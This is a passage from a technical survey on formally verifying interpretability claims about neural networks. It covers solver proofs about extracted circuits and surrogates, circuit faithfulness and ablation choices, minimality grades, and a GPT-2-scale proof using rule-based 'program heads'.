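Of the operations between the disturbance and the logits, only the final BandNorm has several cases. Sparsemax and LeakyReLU also have several cases, but they run before the disturbance enters, so the disturbance cannot change which case applies. Without the final BandNorm, the verifier needs no branch certificate and can use the margin formula, so this check can no longer return "unknown".

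The proof applies only to the model without normalization, so whether the retrained BandNorm model is robust remains open.

#### The size of the encoding

Removing normalization also makes the formulas shorter. Somani measures their size in assertions, the individual statements that the solver has to satisfy together.

| Version of the quote circuit | Assertions per edge |
|---|---|
| With BandNorm | about 113,000 |
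| Without normalization | about 66,000 |
| With program heads, after a new extraction | about 31,000 |

The first two rows are comparable because both versions have the same five edges. Removing BandNorm cut the encoding by about 42%. At roughly 50 assertions per BandNorm instance, the 47,000 assertions removed correspond to about 940 instances. A model this small has only a few normalization layers, so the encoding probably repeats each layer for many inputs and positions.

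The figure of 31,000 comes from a circuit in which symbolic rules determine which positions the attention heads attend to. This circuit also has different edges, so the figure can be compared with the other two only per edge. Even then, the drop from 66,000 reflects both the new attention mechanism and the new set of edges, and the figures do not show how much each contributed.

### From a circuit to a surrogate

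The surrogate experiments use circuits from OpenAI that the solver cannot encode exactly. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. With so few connections, the circuits are small enough for a person to trace by hand.

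In their quote circuit, an early MLP block writes one signal that is positive for any opening quote and another that is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value, so it finds the opening quote and copies its type to the end of the text. Each of the circuit's nine edges is a single nonzero weight, so the count cannot be compared with the three edges of Somani's quote circuit.

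These models use softmax and GELU, so Somani's project *Symbolic Circuit Distillation* works with a substitute:

1. The researcher declares a finite domain D of short token sequences and runs the circuit on all of them.
2. A small ReLU network S, the surrogate, learns to make the same decision as the circuit on every sequence.
3. A search program combines templates into a candidate program P. The templates include counters, on-off switches, threshold tests and small state machines, which move between a few states as they read the tokens.
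4. The solver looks for an x in D with P(x) ≠ d(S, x).

The announcement gives typical sequence lengths of 5 to 10. An alphabet of four tokens, for example, has 1,024 sequences of length 5 and about a million of length 10, so running a tiny circuit on all of them is feasible. The researcher has to supply both the domain and the templates, because the method doesn't include a way to discover the task.

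Once the first step has tabulated the circuit's decision on every sequence in D, the researcher can check whether P matches the circuit on D by comparing P with the table, without S or a solver. A surrogate would be more useful for claims the table cannot settle, such as those about small changes to an embedding. But S may behave differently from the circuit between the listed inputs, so a proof about S would not establish the claim for the circuit.

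### Three links, and what sampling loses

A proof that P matches S supports a conclusion about the original model M only if two other links also hold. Somani states all three links in terms of the projected decision, which is the choice between the candidate tokens.

| Link | What must hold for every x in D | What remains if it is only sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Model to circuit | d(C, x) = d(M, x) | P describes the circuit, but the model may decide differently on untested inputs |
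| Circuit to surrogate | d(S, x) = d(C, x) | P describes the surrogate, but the circuit may decide differently on untested inputs |
| Surrogate to program | P(x) = d(S, x) | P fits some examples, and nothing is proved |

The domain must be the same in every row. If a researcher checks one link on sequences of up to ten tokens and another on sequences of up to five, the combined claim covers only sequences of up to five tokens.

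Errors can add up along the chain. Suppose the program P matches the surrogate S on every input, S differs from the circuit on b inputs, and the circuit differs from the model on a inputs. Then P differs from the model on at most a + b inputs. Checking every input can show that a and b are both zero. If a link is instead tested on 300 random inputs and none mismatch, we can conclude only, with 95% confidence, that its mismatch rate is below about 1%. In a domain of a million inputs, up to about 10,000 could still mismatch. The solver's proof cannot reduce this number, because it covers only the link between the surrogate and the program.

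Hadad and colleagues ran two versions of the same circuit search on image classifiers to measure the differences between a model and its circuit that sampling can miss. One version compared the circuit's logits with the model's on sampled inputs, and the other used a verifier to compare them throughout a continuous region around each input.

The sampled circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout the region in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset, while the verified circuits did so in 100% of cases by construction. On CIFAR-10, the verified circuits kept 19.2 filters on average, compared with 16.5 for the sampled ones. Finding a verified circuit took about 50 minutes, compared with a quarter of a second for a sampled one.

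These percentages do not transfer to short token sequences, where a researcher can avoid sampling altogether by running every input.

The link between model and circuit is the least secure part of the surrogate experiments. Gao and colleagues prune each model until the circuit reaches a target loss on the task, usually 0.15. This selects circuits that perform the task well, but it doesn't require them to agree with the full model on each input. Somani himself says that a circuit chosen for task accuracy should be called a task circuit and is not necessarily faithful to the model.

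His claims have also become more careful. When he announced *Symbolic Circuit Distillation*, he promised a machine-checkable guarantee that the program matches the original circuit. The solver's proof gives that guarantee only when combined with an exhaustive check of the surrogate. The later preprint says that the proof is about the surrogate or a finite table of the circuit's behaviour, and that the original attention computation is not encoded.

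### A refuted program and a proved one

For the quote circuit, the search produced a program that agreed with all the examples used to fit or select it. The solver then found that the program fails on the three-token input [!, ", !]. The program outputs a double quote, while the surrogate and the circuit both output a single quote. Because the circuit also disagrees with the program, the counterexample is not due to an error in the surrogate.

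However, the program is right by the rules of quote closing, because the open quote is a double quote. It fails the query because the query compares it with the circuit, and it doesn't reproduce the circuit's mistake. Gao and colleagues' circuit may make this mistake because it recognizes tokens that combine an opening parenthesis with a quote, as at the start of a function's argument. A quote between two exclamation marks may be unlike anything in the data they used to prune the circuit.

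Somani's search is complete only within its chosen family of templates, and he concludes that the counterexample rules out this family but not every possible program. Some program always matches a circuit on a finite domain, because it can list the circuit's output for each input. It is more useful to know whether a short program matches the circuit, and a different set of templates might contain one.

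For the bracket circuit, the solver proved that a compact program matches the surrogate on the whole declared domain. In this task, the model has to close a list in Python code with one square bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested. This is different from the bracket-type task in the direct experiment.

#### Why the bracket proof does not extend to longer lists

Gao and colleagues traced how their model detects nested lists. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The average depends on both the number of brackets and the length of the text.

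**Example – counting by averaging**

Suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the circuit closes two brackets if the average exceeds 0.3.

| Input | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit closes | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | one | one |
| Nested list | 2 | 5 | 0.4 | two | two |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | one | two |
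| Flat list after a stray bracket | 2 | 6 | 0.33 | two | one |

A program that always gives the correct answer matches this circuit on the first two inputs but not on the last two. A proof that they match over a domain of inputs like the first two would be valid, but it would not reveal the mismatches on the last two.

The real model makes both kinds of error. Gao and colleagues made it close a long nested list with only one bracket. They also made it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. The long nested lists caused the same error in the unpruned model and in dense models of similar ability.

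Gao and colleagues predicted these failures by reading the circuit, without a solver. A description of the mechanism can therefore suggest where a model will fail outside a proved domain, which a proof of equivalence on short sequences cannot do. But they produced the description by hand and say they are only "reasonably confident" in it.

### Exact and frozen encodings of Fourier neural operators

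Besides using a surrogate, one can simplify the solver's task by replacing only the part of the network that is hard to encode. *Can We Formally Verify Neural PDE Surrogates?* (Baheri and Laguna Peralta, 2026) compares this approach with an exact encoding. The surrogates in its title are networks that replace slow physical simulations, not networks fitted to circuits.

Their networks are Fourier neural operators that take the concentration of a substance at N points along a line and predict the concentrations at a later time. Their distinctive step, the spectral convolution, splits the input into waves of different frequencies, multiplies some of them by trained weights, discards the rest and converts the result back into concentrations.

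For a fixed grid and fixed weights, every part of the spectral convolution is linear, so the whole convolution is multiplication by one matrix. Baheri and Laguna Peralta obtain this matrix one column at a time by running the convolution on vectors that contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Because the convolution is linear, these runs determine its output on every input, apart from rounding. A ReLU surrogate fitted to a circuit can match it on every tested input and still differ on others, because both functions are nonlinear.

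The exact encoding uses the full matrix. The frozen encoding runs the spectral step on one reference input and inserts the result as a constant, while the rest of the network still depends on the input. For a network with hidden width H and L layers, this reduces the number of terms from order N²H²L to order NH²L. However, the solver is then checking a different network, which is guaranteed to match the original only at the reference input.

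**Example – two wrong answers from freezing**

Suppose a layer adds its input x to the output of a spectral step, and the claim is that the result z is never negative for x between 0 and 1.

| Spectral step | Original layer | Reference input | Frozen layer | Solver's answer for the frozen layer | Original layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2x | z = −x | x = 0 | z = x | unsat, so the claim appears proved | false, since x = 1 gives −1 |
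| −0.5x | z = 0.5x | x = 1 | z = x − 0.5 | sat, for example x = 0.2 with z = −0.3 | true, and x = 0.2 gives 0.1 |

With the exact encoding, both sat and unsat answers hold for the original network, assuming that network computes with real numbers, without rounding. With the frozen encoding, an unsat answer proves nothing about the original network. A sat answer gives a candidate counterexample, which is valid only if the original network also violates the property on that input.

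#### What the solver found

Baheri and Laguna Peralta tested the exact encoding on ten networks with 85 to 117 parameters. Six were entirely linear, and four had one layer of ReLUs. They checked whether the predicted concentrations never become negative when the inputs lie between 0.1 and 5 and neighbouring points do not differ too much. They also checked whether the average concentration never rises by more than 0.05.

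| Encoding and networks | No negative concentrations | Average does not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, 6 linear networks | 2 proofs, 4 counterexamples | 6 counterexamples |
| Exact, 4 ReLU networks | 1 counterexample, 3 timeouts | 4 counterexamples |
| Frozen, 8 other networks | 8 proofs about the frozen networks only | 3 confirmed counterexamples, 1 unconfirmed, 4 timeouts |

Both valid proofs are for linear networks, where ordinary linear programming could calculate the lowest possible concentration at each point. The proofs therefore do not show what an SMT solver adds. With ReLUs, even the smallest grid has 16 units and up to 65,536 activation patterns.

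The three queries that timed out involved real violations. A gradient search, which repeatedly adjusts an input to push the output lower, found negative concentrations in all four ReLU networks. But in Somani's BandNorm experiment, the search for a changed decision found none. An undecided query therefore doesn't indicate whether the claim is true or false, though other methods can sometimes settle it.

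The frozen networks had up to 3,249 parameters and grids of up to 64 points, and the solver took at most 2.2 seconds to prove that each one keeps concentrations from becoming negative. None of the original networks produced a negative concentration on the test data, but this is evidence from samples, which Baheri and Laguna Peralta do not treat as a guarantee. For the other property, they ran each counterexample from a frozen network on the original network. In three of the four cases, the average rose by 0.25 to 0.63, clearly violating the limit of 0.05. In the fourth, it rose by 0.02, which is within the limit.

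## Whether a proof about the circuit holds for the model

A proof about a circuit carries over to the full model M only if the circuit is faithful to it, which for projected decisions means

d(C, x) = d(M, x) for every x in D.

### Faithful circuits and task circuits

A proof that the circuit matches the program P on a given domain shows that the model matches P there too, provided the circuit is faithful, meaning that it matches the model on that domain. More generally, any two of these three matches imply the third.

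A search that rewards only correct answers may not find a faithful circuit. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens and gets 990 of 1,000 prompts right. A faithful circuit has to repeat the model's ten mistakes, so it can't also match P, which requires the correct answer on those prompts. A circuit that matches P is a task circuit in Somani's sense.

This conflict disappears if the model makes no mistakes on the domain. The small model in the direct experiments reached 100% accuracy, and each of its tasks has 128 possible inputs. If that accuracy was measured on all 128, the two verified circuits agree with the model on every decision.

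Checking faithfulness on a listed domain requires running the full model on every prompt, and those runs already show whether the model matches P, without the circuit. The circuit is meant to explain how the model reaches its decisions, but it can reach the same decisions in a different way.

### What replaces the deleted parts

The same subgraph can be faithful under one replacement value and unfaithful under another. Researchers mostly use zero, the component's mean over a set of inputs (Hadad and colleagues use 100 random training images), or a value sampled from a run on a different input.

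**Example – one circuit, three replacements**

A model chooses the double quote if h + m is positive and the single quote if it is negative. The circuit keeps h and deletes m. The value of m depends only on the length of the prompt, and its mean is 3.2. In the last column, m comes from a prompt of the other length.

| Prompt | h | m | Model | Zero | Mean | Sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| short, double | −3 | 4 | 1, double | −3, single | 0.2, double | −0.6, single |
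| short, single | −5 | 4 | −1, single | −5, single | −1.8, single | −2.6, single |
| long, double | −1.4 | 2.4 | 1, double | −1.4, single | 1.8, double | 2.6, double |
| long, single | −3.4 | 2.4 | −1, single | −3.4, single | −0.2, single | 0.6, double |

If m is replaced with its mean, the circuit agrees with the model on all four prompts. Replacing m with zero makes the circuit always choose the single quote, because m also supplies a steady positive offset that h needs. This offset carries no information about the quote, so the failure is little evidence of which component detects quotes. With sampled values, the circuit fails on two prompts because h and m both vary with length and the replacement breaks the match between them. Using the mean does not reveal this dependence.

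Replacing values with sampled ones instead of a constant makes the claim stronger and the check slower, because the circuit must agree with the model for every pair of a prompt and a source for the replacement values. A domain of 1,280 prompts has about 1.6 million such pairs.

Somani's circuits all use zero ablation, so his results on faithfulness, like those on edge necessity, could change under another replacement.

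### Held-out tests at GPT-2 scale

Somani extracted circuits for quote closing and bracket type from his GPT-2-scale model and tested them on prompts he had not used to choose the circuits.

Somani's pilot dataset had 128 rows, but these were 16 templates repeated eight times, so the circuits' nominally perfect scores on it mean little. If the prompts were random draws, 128 different successes would put the failure rate below about 2.3% with 95% confidence, but 16 only put it below about 17%. He keeps the pilot on record but does not use it as evidence.

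He then ran three rounds of tests, each with a new set of prompts that he tested on only once. After each round, he added those prompts to the development set for the next.

| Round | Prompts for choosing the circuits | New test prompts | Quote circuit | Bracket circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | 256 | 256/256 | 247/256 |
| B | 512 | 256 | 256/256 | 255/256 |
| C | 768 | 512 | 511/512, with 17 edges | 512/512, with 340 edges |

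In round A, the bracket circuit was perfect on its development prompts but failed on nine new ones. Before round C, Somani changed the selection rule to prefer the circuit with the largest worst-case margin and to consider the number of edges only after that. The bracket circuit then passed, but it had grown to 158 nodes, including all 144 attention heads. A model of this size has 158 components in total (144 heads, 12 MLP blocks, an embedding and an output), so the search apparently removed connections but no components.

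The quote circuit missed one prompt in round C, but its predecessors may have been no better. A circuit that fails on one prompt in 512 still has about a 61% chance of passing a test of 256 random prompts, so the earlier perfect scores were compatible with a small failure rate. Likewise, the bracket circuit's perfect score of 512 out of 512 only puts its failure rate below about 0.6%. Somani describes his scores as measurements, not proofs.

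Both tasks require the model to find an opening character and copy its type. He concludes that the difference in circuit size comes from how the model spreads the two behaviours over its components, not from how complicated the tasks are. This is plausible, but the tests cover one model and one type of replacement. Some of the 144 heads may contribute mainly a steady offset, like m in the example above, and a search with mean replacement might have removed them.

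After round C, Somani stopped looking for an exact sparse circuit in the existing model. He defined the domain as all 1,280 prompts from that round and rebuilt the quote circuit to work on them.

### A second route to the same answer

Even if a circuit always agrees with the model, other parts of the model may also produce the behaviour. Somani tested this by deleting parts of the full model instead of running the circuit alone. At that stage, the quote circuit contained two attention heads, head 11 in layer 7 and head 0 in layer 9.

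With both heads set to zero, the model still decided 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly, or 98.1%. With the whole circuit set to zero, it decided 710 correctly. Half the prompts need a double quote and half a single one, so a model that always gave the same answer would get 640 right.

The model therefore has a backup route for closing quotes that doesn't need either head. The much larger drop when the whole circuit is missing may mean that the two routes share earlier components, but the counts alone don't establish this. Somani ran the test before he changed the model's attention, so his later training didn't create the backup.

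In the rebuilt circuit, deleting the layer 7 head leaves only 640 correct decisions, the same number as always giving one fixed answer. The isolated circuit therefore needs that head, while the original model can do without both heads on nearly every prompt. This comparison is approximate because a symbolic program chooses the rebuilt head's positions. It still shows that a proof of edge necessity in the circuit doesn't extend to the model, because the proof leaves out the model's backup route.

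This limits what someone can do with a verified circuit. If a developer tried to stop the model from closing quotes by switching off the two heads that appear to do it, at most 24 of the 1,280 decisions would change from right to wrong.

### Proving agreement over a continuous region

For continuous regions of inputs, Hadad and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR, prove faithfulness by joining the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input, which they call a siamese encoding. For image classifiers, the verifier tries to rule out any input z such that

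z lies in the region, and |logit(M, z) − logit(C, z)| > δ,

where the logit is the score for the correct class and δ is the tolerance.

Because the circuit and the model share an input, the verifier can bound the difference between their outputs directly, as it can for two attention scores that share a query. This can give much tighter bounds than treating the two outputs as independent.

Hadad and colleagues search for a circuit in the usual way, trying to remove one component at a time and working backwards from the last layers. They set a component to zero only if the verifier, α,β-CROWN, proves that the remaining circuit still agrees with the model throughout the region. If a query reaches its 45-second search limit, they keep the component.

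Each circuit covers small regions around three images of the same class or, for TaxiNet, around three runway images. The table compares the certified circuits with those from an otherwise identical search that checks only the three images. Sizes and times are averages over at least 100 circuits for each dataset.

| Dataset | Components in the network | Size, sampled | Size, certified | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Time for a certified circuit |
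|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The percentages leave out the 1% to 5% of sampled circuits whose final check timed out. For MNIST, the paper gives the number of neurons as 31 in one place and 34 in another, but the layer sizes add up to 34.

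These results show that agreement at three points is poor evidence of agreement around them, but not that only a verifier can do better. The sampled search tested only unaltered images, and a search that also tested random or adversarial changes would have been a stronger baseline.

#### Agreement on a score and agreement on a decision

The tolerance applies only to the score of the correct class, so a certified circuit can predict a different class from the model. Suppose the model scores the correct class at 5 and the runner-up at 4, while the circuit scores them at 3.5 and 4. The correct class's score differs by 1.5, which is within the MNIST tolerance of 2, but the circuit predicts the runner-up. A circuit can also predict every class correctly but violate the tolerance because its scores are much higher than the model's.

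On MNIST, Hadad and colleagues also tried a criterion closer to the projected decision. It requires the circuit to keep the model's winning class ahead of the runner-up by at least half the original margin. Under this criterion, 73% of the sampled circuits held throughout the region. They averaged 5.2 neurons, compared with 12.0 for the certified circuits. The choice of criterion therefore strongly affects both the failure rate and circuit size.

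#### How the region affects the circuit

A larger input region requires a larger circuit. When each MNIST pixel can change by up to 0.005, the certified circuits have 14.5 neurons on average. At 0.05, they average 28.8 of the network's 34 neurons, and none of the sampled circuits hold. On TaxiNet, the certified circuits average 7.9 of 8 filters when the allowed change doubles from 0.005 to 0.01. As with Somani's bracket circuit, requiring exact agreement can leave almost nothing to remove, in which case the proof is still valid but the circuit explains little.

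The four networks are small vision models without attention. Applying the method to a language model would be much harder, because half of the paired network is the full model. The verifier would have to handle every attention head, including those the researcher left out of the circuit to keep the formula small. The paper lists transformers among the remaining challenges for verification.

### Proving agreement for a range of replaced values

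The proofs so far set the deleted components to zero. Hadad and colleagues also prove a property they call patching robustness, in which the input stays fixed and the replaced values vary. It requires that

|logit(C, x, with the deleted parts as they are on z) − logit(M, x)| ≤ δ for every z in the region.

The encoding again has two branches, but with separate inputs. A full copy of the model runs on z, while the circuit runs on x and takes the value of every deleted component from the copy. The verifier therefore covers infinitely many sampled replacements at once, and it considers only combinations of values that some real input produces.

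The table shows how often circuits found with zero or mean replacement pass this test. Circuits from the certified search always pass, because the search checks the property at each step.

| Dataset | Found with zero | Found with mean | Time for a certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 90 minutes |
| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 48 minutes |
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 12 minutes |
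| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 3 minutes |

Neither zero nor the mean is consistently better. The CIFAR-10 percentages are the least reliable because they exclude the 31% of checks that timed out.

The test is also mild, because the inputs z all lie close to x and the deleted components therefore keep nearly their original values. If the region shrank to the single point x, every replaced value would equal the original one, and even an empty circuit would pass. The MNIST results fit this pattern, with certified circuits of 11.3 neurons for changes of up to 0.005 per pixel and 23.2 neurons for changes of up to 0.05. In a later experiment, the search once returned an empty circuit, which the paper excludes from its results.

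A harder test would take the replaced values from inputs that require a different answer. For quote closing, the circuit could run on a prompt with a double quote while the deleted parts take their values from a prompt with a single quote. If the model still chose the double quote, the information about the quote would have to pass through the circuit. Somani's backup route suggests that his two heads might fail this test, because the rest of the model would push the output toward the wrong quote.

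### Four grades of minimality

Researchers usually want the smallest circuit that is still faithful, but "smallest" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades and illustrate them with a network that combines six components by XOR. The XOR of several bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are bits, and the components are

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ = 0.

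The terms v₂ and v₃ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, so the network outputs x₂. A circuit is faithful here if it also outputs x₂ for all four inputs.

| Grade | What must hold, besides faithfulness | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks faithfulness | all six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any one component or group breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
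| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The full network is only quasi-minimal, because removing v₁ breaks it but removing v₆ changes nothing. The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ breaks if any one component is removed, yet it still works if v₂ and v₃ are removed together. The circuit v₂, v₄ outputs x₁ XOR x₁ XOR x₂ = x₂ and breaks if either or both of its components are removed, but v₁ alone produces the same output.

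For the weakest grade, the paper uses the first five components and states that they meet no stricter grade. This is wrong because removing any one of them changes the output for some input, so that circuit is also locally minimal.

#### Where edge necessity fits

Edge necessity requires that removing each edge changes at least one decision, while local minimality requires that removing each edge makes the circuit unfaithful. The two are equivalent if faithfulness is defined as agreeing with the model on every decision in the domain and the circuit meets that definition, because any changed decision is then a new disagreement with the model.

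Otherwise they can come apart:

- If faithfulness means agreement on at least 99% of prompts, deleting an edge may change one decision in 1,280 and leave the circuit faithful. The edge is necessary, but the circuit is not locally minimal.
- If faithfulness means scores within a tolerance, deleting an edge may move a score too far without changing a decision. The edge then matters for faithfulness but has no witness.
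- If the circuit was never faithful, edge necessity can still hold, while none of the four grades applies.

Edge necessity gives at best the second-weakest grade. The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ has a witness for every component but is three times as large as it needs to be.

#### Searching for smaller circuits

Stronger grades of minimality require more faithfulness checks. For a network of 34 neurons, a binary search needs about six checks to find a quasi-minimal circuit. Finding a locally minimal circuit requires repeated passes over the remaining components until none can be removed, which takes at most about 600 checks.

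A search that removes one component at a time can miss a smaller faithful circuit, because adding components to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues give a network with three hidden units, where v₁ and v₂ both compute max(0, x), v₃ passes on x, and the output is v₁ − v₂ + v₃. For x between 0 and 1, the output is x. The circuit with v₃ alone is faithful under zero ablation. Adding v₁ makes it output 2x, and then adding v₂ makes it output x again. Removing any single unit from the full network makes it unfaithful, so the search never reaches v₃ alone.

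The paper proves that if adding components can never break faithfulness, a single pass yields a subset-minimal circuit. It also proves that adding components can never break faithfulness if the circuit satisfies both kinds of robustness, the region of replaced values includes the input region, and any mixture of activations from different inputs could also be produced by a single input.

The last requirement is strict, and the same three-unit network violates it. Units v₁ and v₂ always have equal values, so no input produces a mixture in which they differ. When the units outside the circuit take their values from another input z, v₃ alone still outputs z − z + x = x, but v₁ and v₃ together output 2x − z, so adding v₁ again breaks faithfulness. Any network with two copies of the same signal has this problem, and the backup route in Somani's model suggests that such copies are common. Subset-minimality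 is therefore guaranteed only for networks shown to meet the requirement.

Under the same condition, one can also find the smallest circuit by looking for sets of components whose removal breaks the full network. Suppose a circuit works only if it contains a and at least one of b and c. Then removing {a} breaks the network, and so does removing {b, c}. Any working circuit needs at least one member of each such set, so the smallest choice that includes one from each, such as {a, b}, is the smallest circuit. If the search covers only small sets, the result is a lower bound on the circuit's size. In this example, a search limited to single components would find only {a} and show that a working circuit needs at least one component.

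Hadad and colleagues ran this search on the MNIST network for 50 images, with sets of up to three neurons. Each image took thousands of queries, spread over 14 parallel processes. No circuit from the simpler search was smaller than the lower bound, and some matched it. If the condition holds, those that matched it are the smallest possible.

### Proofs about the whole model

Compact proofs, such as the accuracy bounds by Gross and colleagues, avoid the gap between circuit and model because they apply to the full network, without deleting any part of it. The interpretation is used only to shorten the proof.

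**Example – an interpretation as a shortcut**

Suppose the margin for the correct answer is the sum of two parts: a contribution from the mechanism that the researcher understands, and a contribution from everything else. If everything else can lower the margin by at most R, then

margin of the model ≥ contribution of the mechanism − R.

The model is correct on every input where the mechanism contributes more than R. If the mechanism does so on 940 of 1,000 inputs, the model's accuracy is at least 94%. The proof takes less computation than running the model on every input if the researcher can count those 940 inputs from the mechanism's structure and calculate R from the weights.

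If the researcher has misunderstood the mechanism, this method still gives a bound that is true of the model, but the bound will be weak because the mechanism's calculated contribution will be small or R will be large. With an extracted circuit, the solver can prove a strong statement that is true of the circuit but false of the model, and the researcher can't tell this from the proof.

The drawback is that the bounds are weak. The shortest proof by Gross and colleagues guaranteed far less than the model's actual accuracy. In a larger model, the effects of the unexplained parts would add up quickly. If 142 heads lie outside the mechanism and each can lower the margin by 0.05, R is already 7.1. A backup route weakens the bound further. It usually helps the model, but a worst-case bound has to allow for it pushing towards the wrong answer.

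A compact proof gives a percentage and may not identify the inputs that fail, whereas a refuted equivalence claim comes with a counterexample. Hadad and colleagues point to a later paper by Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2025), which extends this proof-based work to networks trained on a different family of algebraic tasks.

### Agreement inside the network

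None of these results compares the intermediate steps of an explanation with those of the model. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025), the later version of a paper on a 2-SAT solver, argues that a valid interpretation should match the model at each step as well as in its final output.

The model and the proposed program are divided into the same number of steps. One function translates the model's vectors into the program's symbols, and another translates symbols back into vectors. The interpretation must satisfy four axioms, each with an error rate of at most ε on inputs from a given distribution.

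| Axiom | Test |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | Run the model and the program from the start to step i. Their states match after translation. |
| Component equivalence | Give step i of the program the model's own translated state. The states after that step match. |
| Prefix replaceability | Run the program up to step i, translate back and let the model finish. The final output stays the same. |
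| Component replaceability | Replace only step i of the model with the program's version. The final output stays the same. |

The prefix versions are necessary because errors can build up. If each of 20 steps is wrong on a different 5% of inputs, the whole chain could be wrong on every input.

Palumbo and colleagues estimate the error rates from test data, so checking these axioms gives statistical evidence rather than proof. They describe the axioms as a minimal set that may not always be sufficient.

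#### A better output from a worse explanation

The main case is a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula is satisfiable. Each formula has ten clauses, with two alternatives per clause, and up to five variables. The model is right on 99.76% of test formulas. In the proposed interpretation, the first layer parses the formula into clauses. In the second layer, 34 neurons test the formula under different truth values for the variables, and the model answers "satisfiable" if any of them is active.

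The parsing step matched on all 80,000 test formulas, ignoring order within clauses. The paper compares two descriptions of the 34 neurons. The simple one lists assignments for each neuron and predicts that the neuron is active if the formula is true under any of them. The detailed one uses decision trees, which can also represent assignments that make a neuron less active.

| Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) | Simple lists | Decision trees |
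|---|---|---|
| Predicted pattern of active neurons is wrong | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Final output changes after replacement | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The simple description preserves the output better but is much worse at predicting what the neurons do. Testing only the final answers would have ranked the less accurate description of the mechanism higher.

The result also depends on the translation back into vectors, which gives each active neuron a value of 2, although a neuron counts as active at 0.5 or above. Without this amplification, replacing the neurons with the simple lists changes 13.5% of outputs, and replacing them with the decision trees changes 24.9%.

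A second case shows how much freedom the translation allows. An earlier study by Nanda and colleagues explained how a transformer adds numbers modulo 113 by calculating with sines and cosines. This explanation matches perfectly on the test data if two internal states count as equal whenever they have the same effect on the rest of the computation, but its middle step fails on every input if the values have to agree after rounding to one decimal place.

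Somani's equivalence proof compares only final decisions, so it would hold under either description of the 2-SAT neurons as long as the answers were right. His quote circuit would allow a stricter check. Someone could state which symbol each component should produce, such as the position of the opening quote after the MLP block and its type after the attention head. They could then test all four axioms on every prompt in the domain of 1,280, which would give exact error rates instead of estimates.

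## A proof at GPT-2 scale with attention replaced by a program

Somani called direct verification at GPT-2 scale "not currently tractable" in the first version of his preprint, from May 2026, and named a proof about a circuit of that size as the next milestone. The July 28 version reports such a proof. He made it possible by altering the model until it contained a circuit simple enough to check, not by making the solver faster.

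He started from the GPT-2-scale model with sparsemax and LeakyReLU, from which he had already removed normalization. He then:

1. replaced the attention heads in the quote circuit with program heads
2. trained a small set of weights inside those heads on the quote task
3. extracted a new circuit from the altered model
4. checked the four claims on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts.

### How a program head works

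An ordinary head multiplies queries by keys to determine which positions it reads. A program head uses a fixed rule about tokens and positions instead. In Somani's small rule language, a rule can test which token is at a position, refer to absolute or relative positions, use fixed offsets, and combine tests with and, or and not. For quote closing, one possible rule is "read every earlier position that holds a quote character".

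The rest of the head is still learned. At position i, it adds this vector to the residual stream:

c(i) = W_O W_V Σ a(i,j) · x(j), taken over all positions j up to i.

Here x(j) is the vector the head reads at position j, W_V and W_O are the head's value and output matrices, and the rule sets the attention weights a(i,j). The rule depends only on the text, so every a(i,j) is a known number once the prompt is fixed. The rule replaces the query-key product, and the product of weight and value has one known factor. For a given prompt, the head is therefore linear in the vectors x(j), even if they are unknown.

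Somani first tried replacing attention with a program on his small model. He accepted a program only if the model still made the same decision on every input in the domain, but the program did not have to reproduce the head's attention weights. The accepted programs still chose similar positions to the original heads. The number of positions that both chose, divided by the number that either chose, ranged from 0.69 to 0.88. Sparsemax probably made the heads easier to imitate, because they read only 1.33 positions on average, compared with 3.5 with softmax.

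### How retraining bypassed the programs

After installing the programs, Somani retrained the small model to restore its behaviour, which he calls healing. He tried three training objectives.

| Objective | What training rewarded | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Correct behaviour | The model learned a route around the programs |
| Ablation-aware | Correct behaviour that depends on each replaced head | Each replaced head became important, but the behaviour also moved to another head further on |
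| Core-aware | The same, with heads deleted singly and together, in both the full model and a circuit chosen in advance | The programs remained necessary after he replaced the additional head too |

The plain objective failed, but the outputs did not show it. In one run, the KL divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, was only 7.4 × 10⁻⁶, yet the model could still bypass the program. The objective scores only outputs, so it does not reward the use of a particular head, and training can adjust any weight in the model.

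With the third objective, Somani allowed himself one extra round of replacing the newly involved head with a program and extracting the circuit again. The resulting quote and bracket circuits contain no query-key products and passed all four checks. This worked in a very small model, but in a model with 144 heads, a behaviour could move to many more heads, and each extra round would add another program.

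### Why constrained calibration cannot create a bypass

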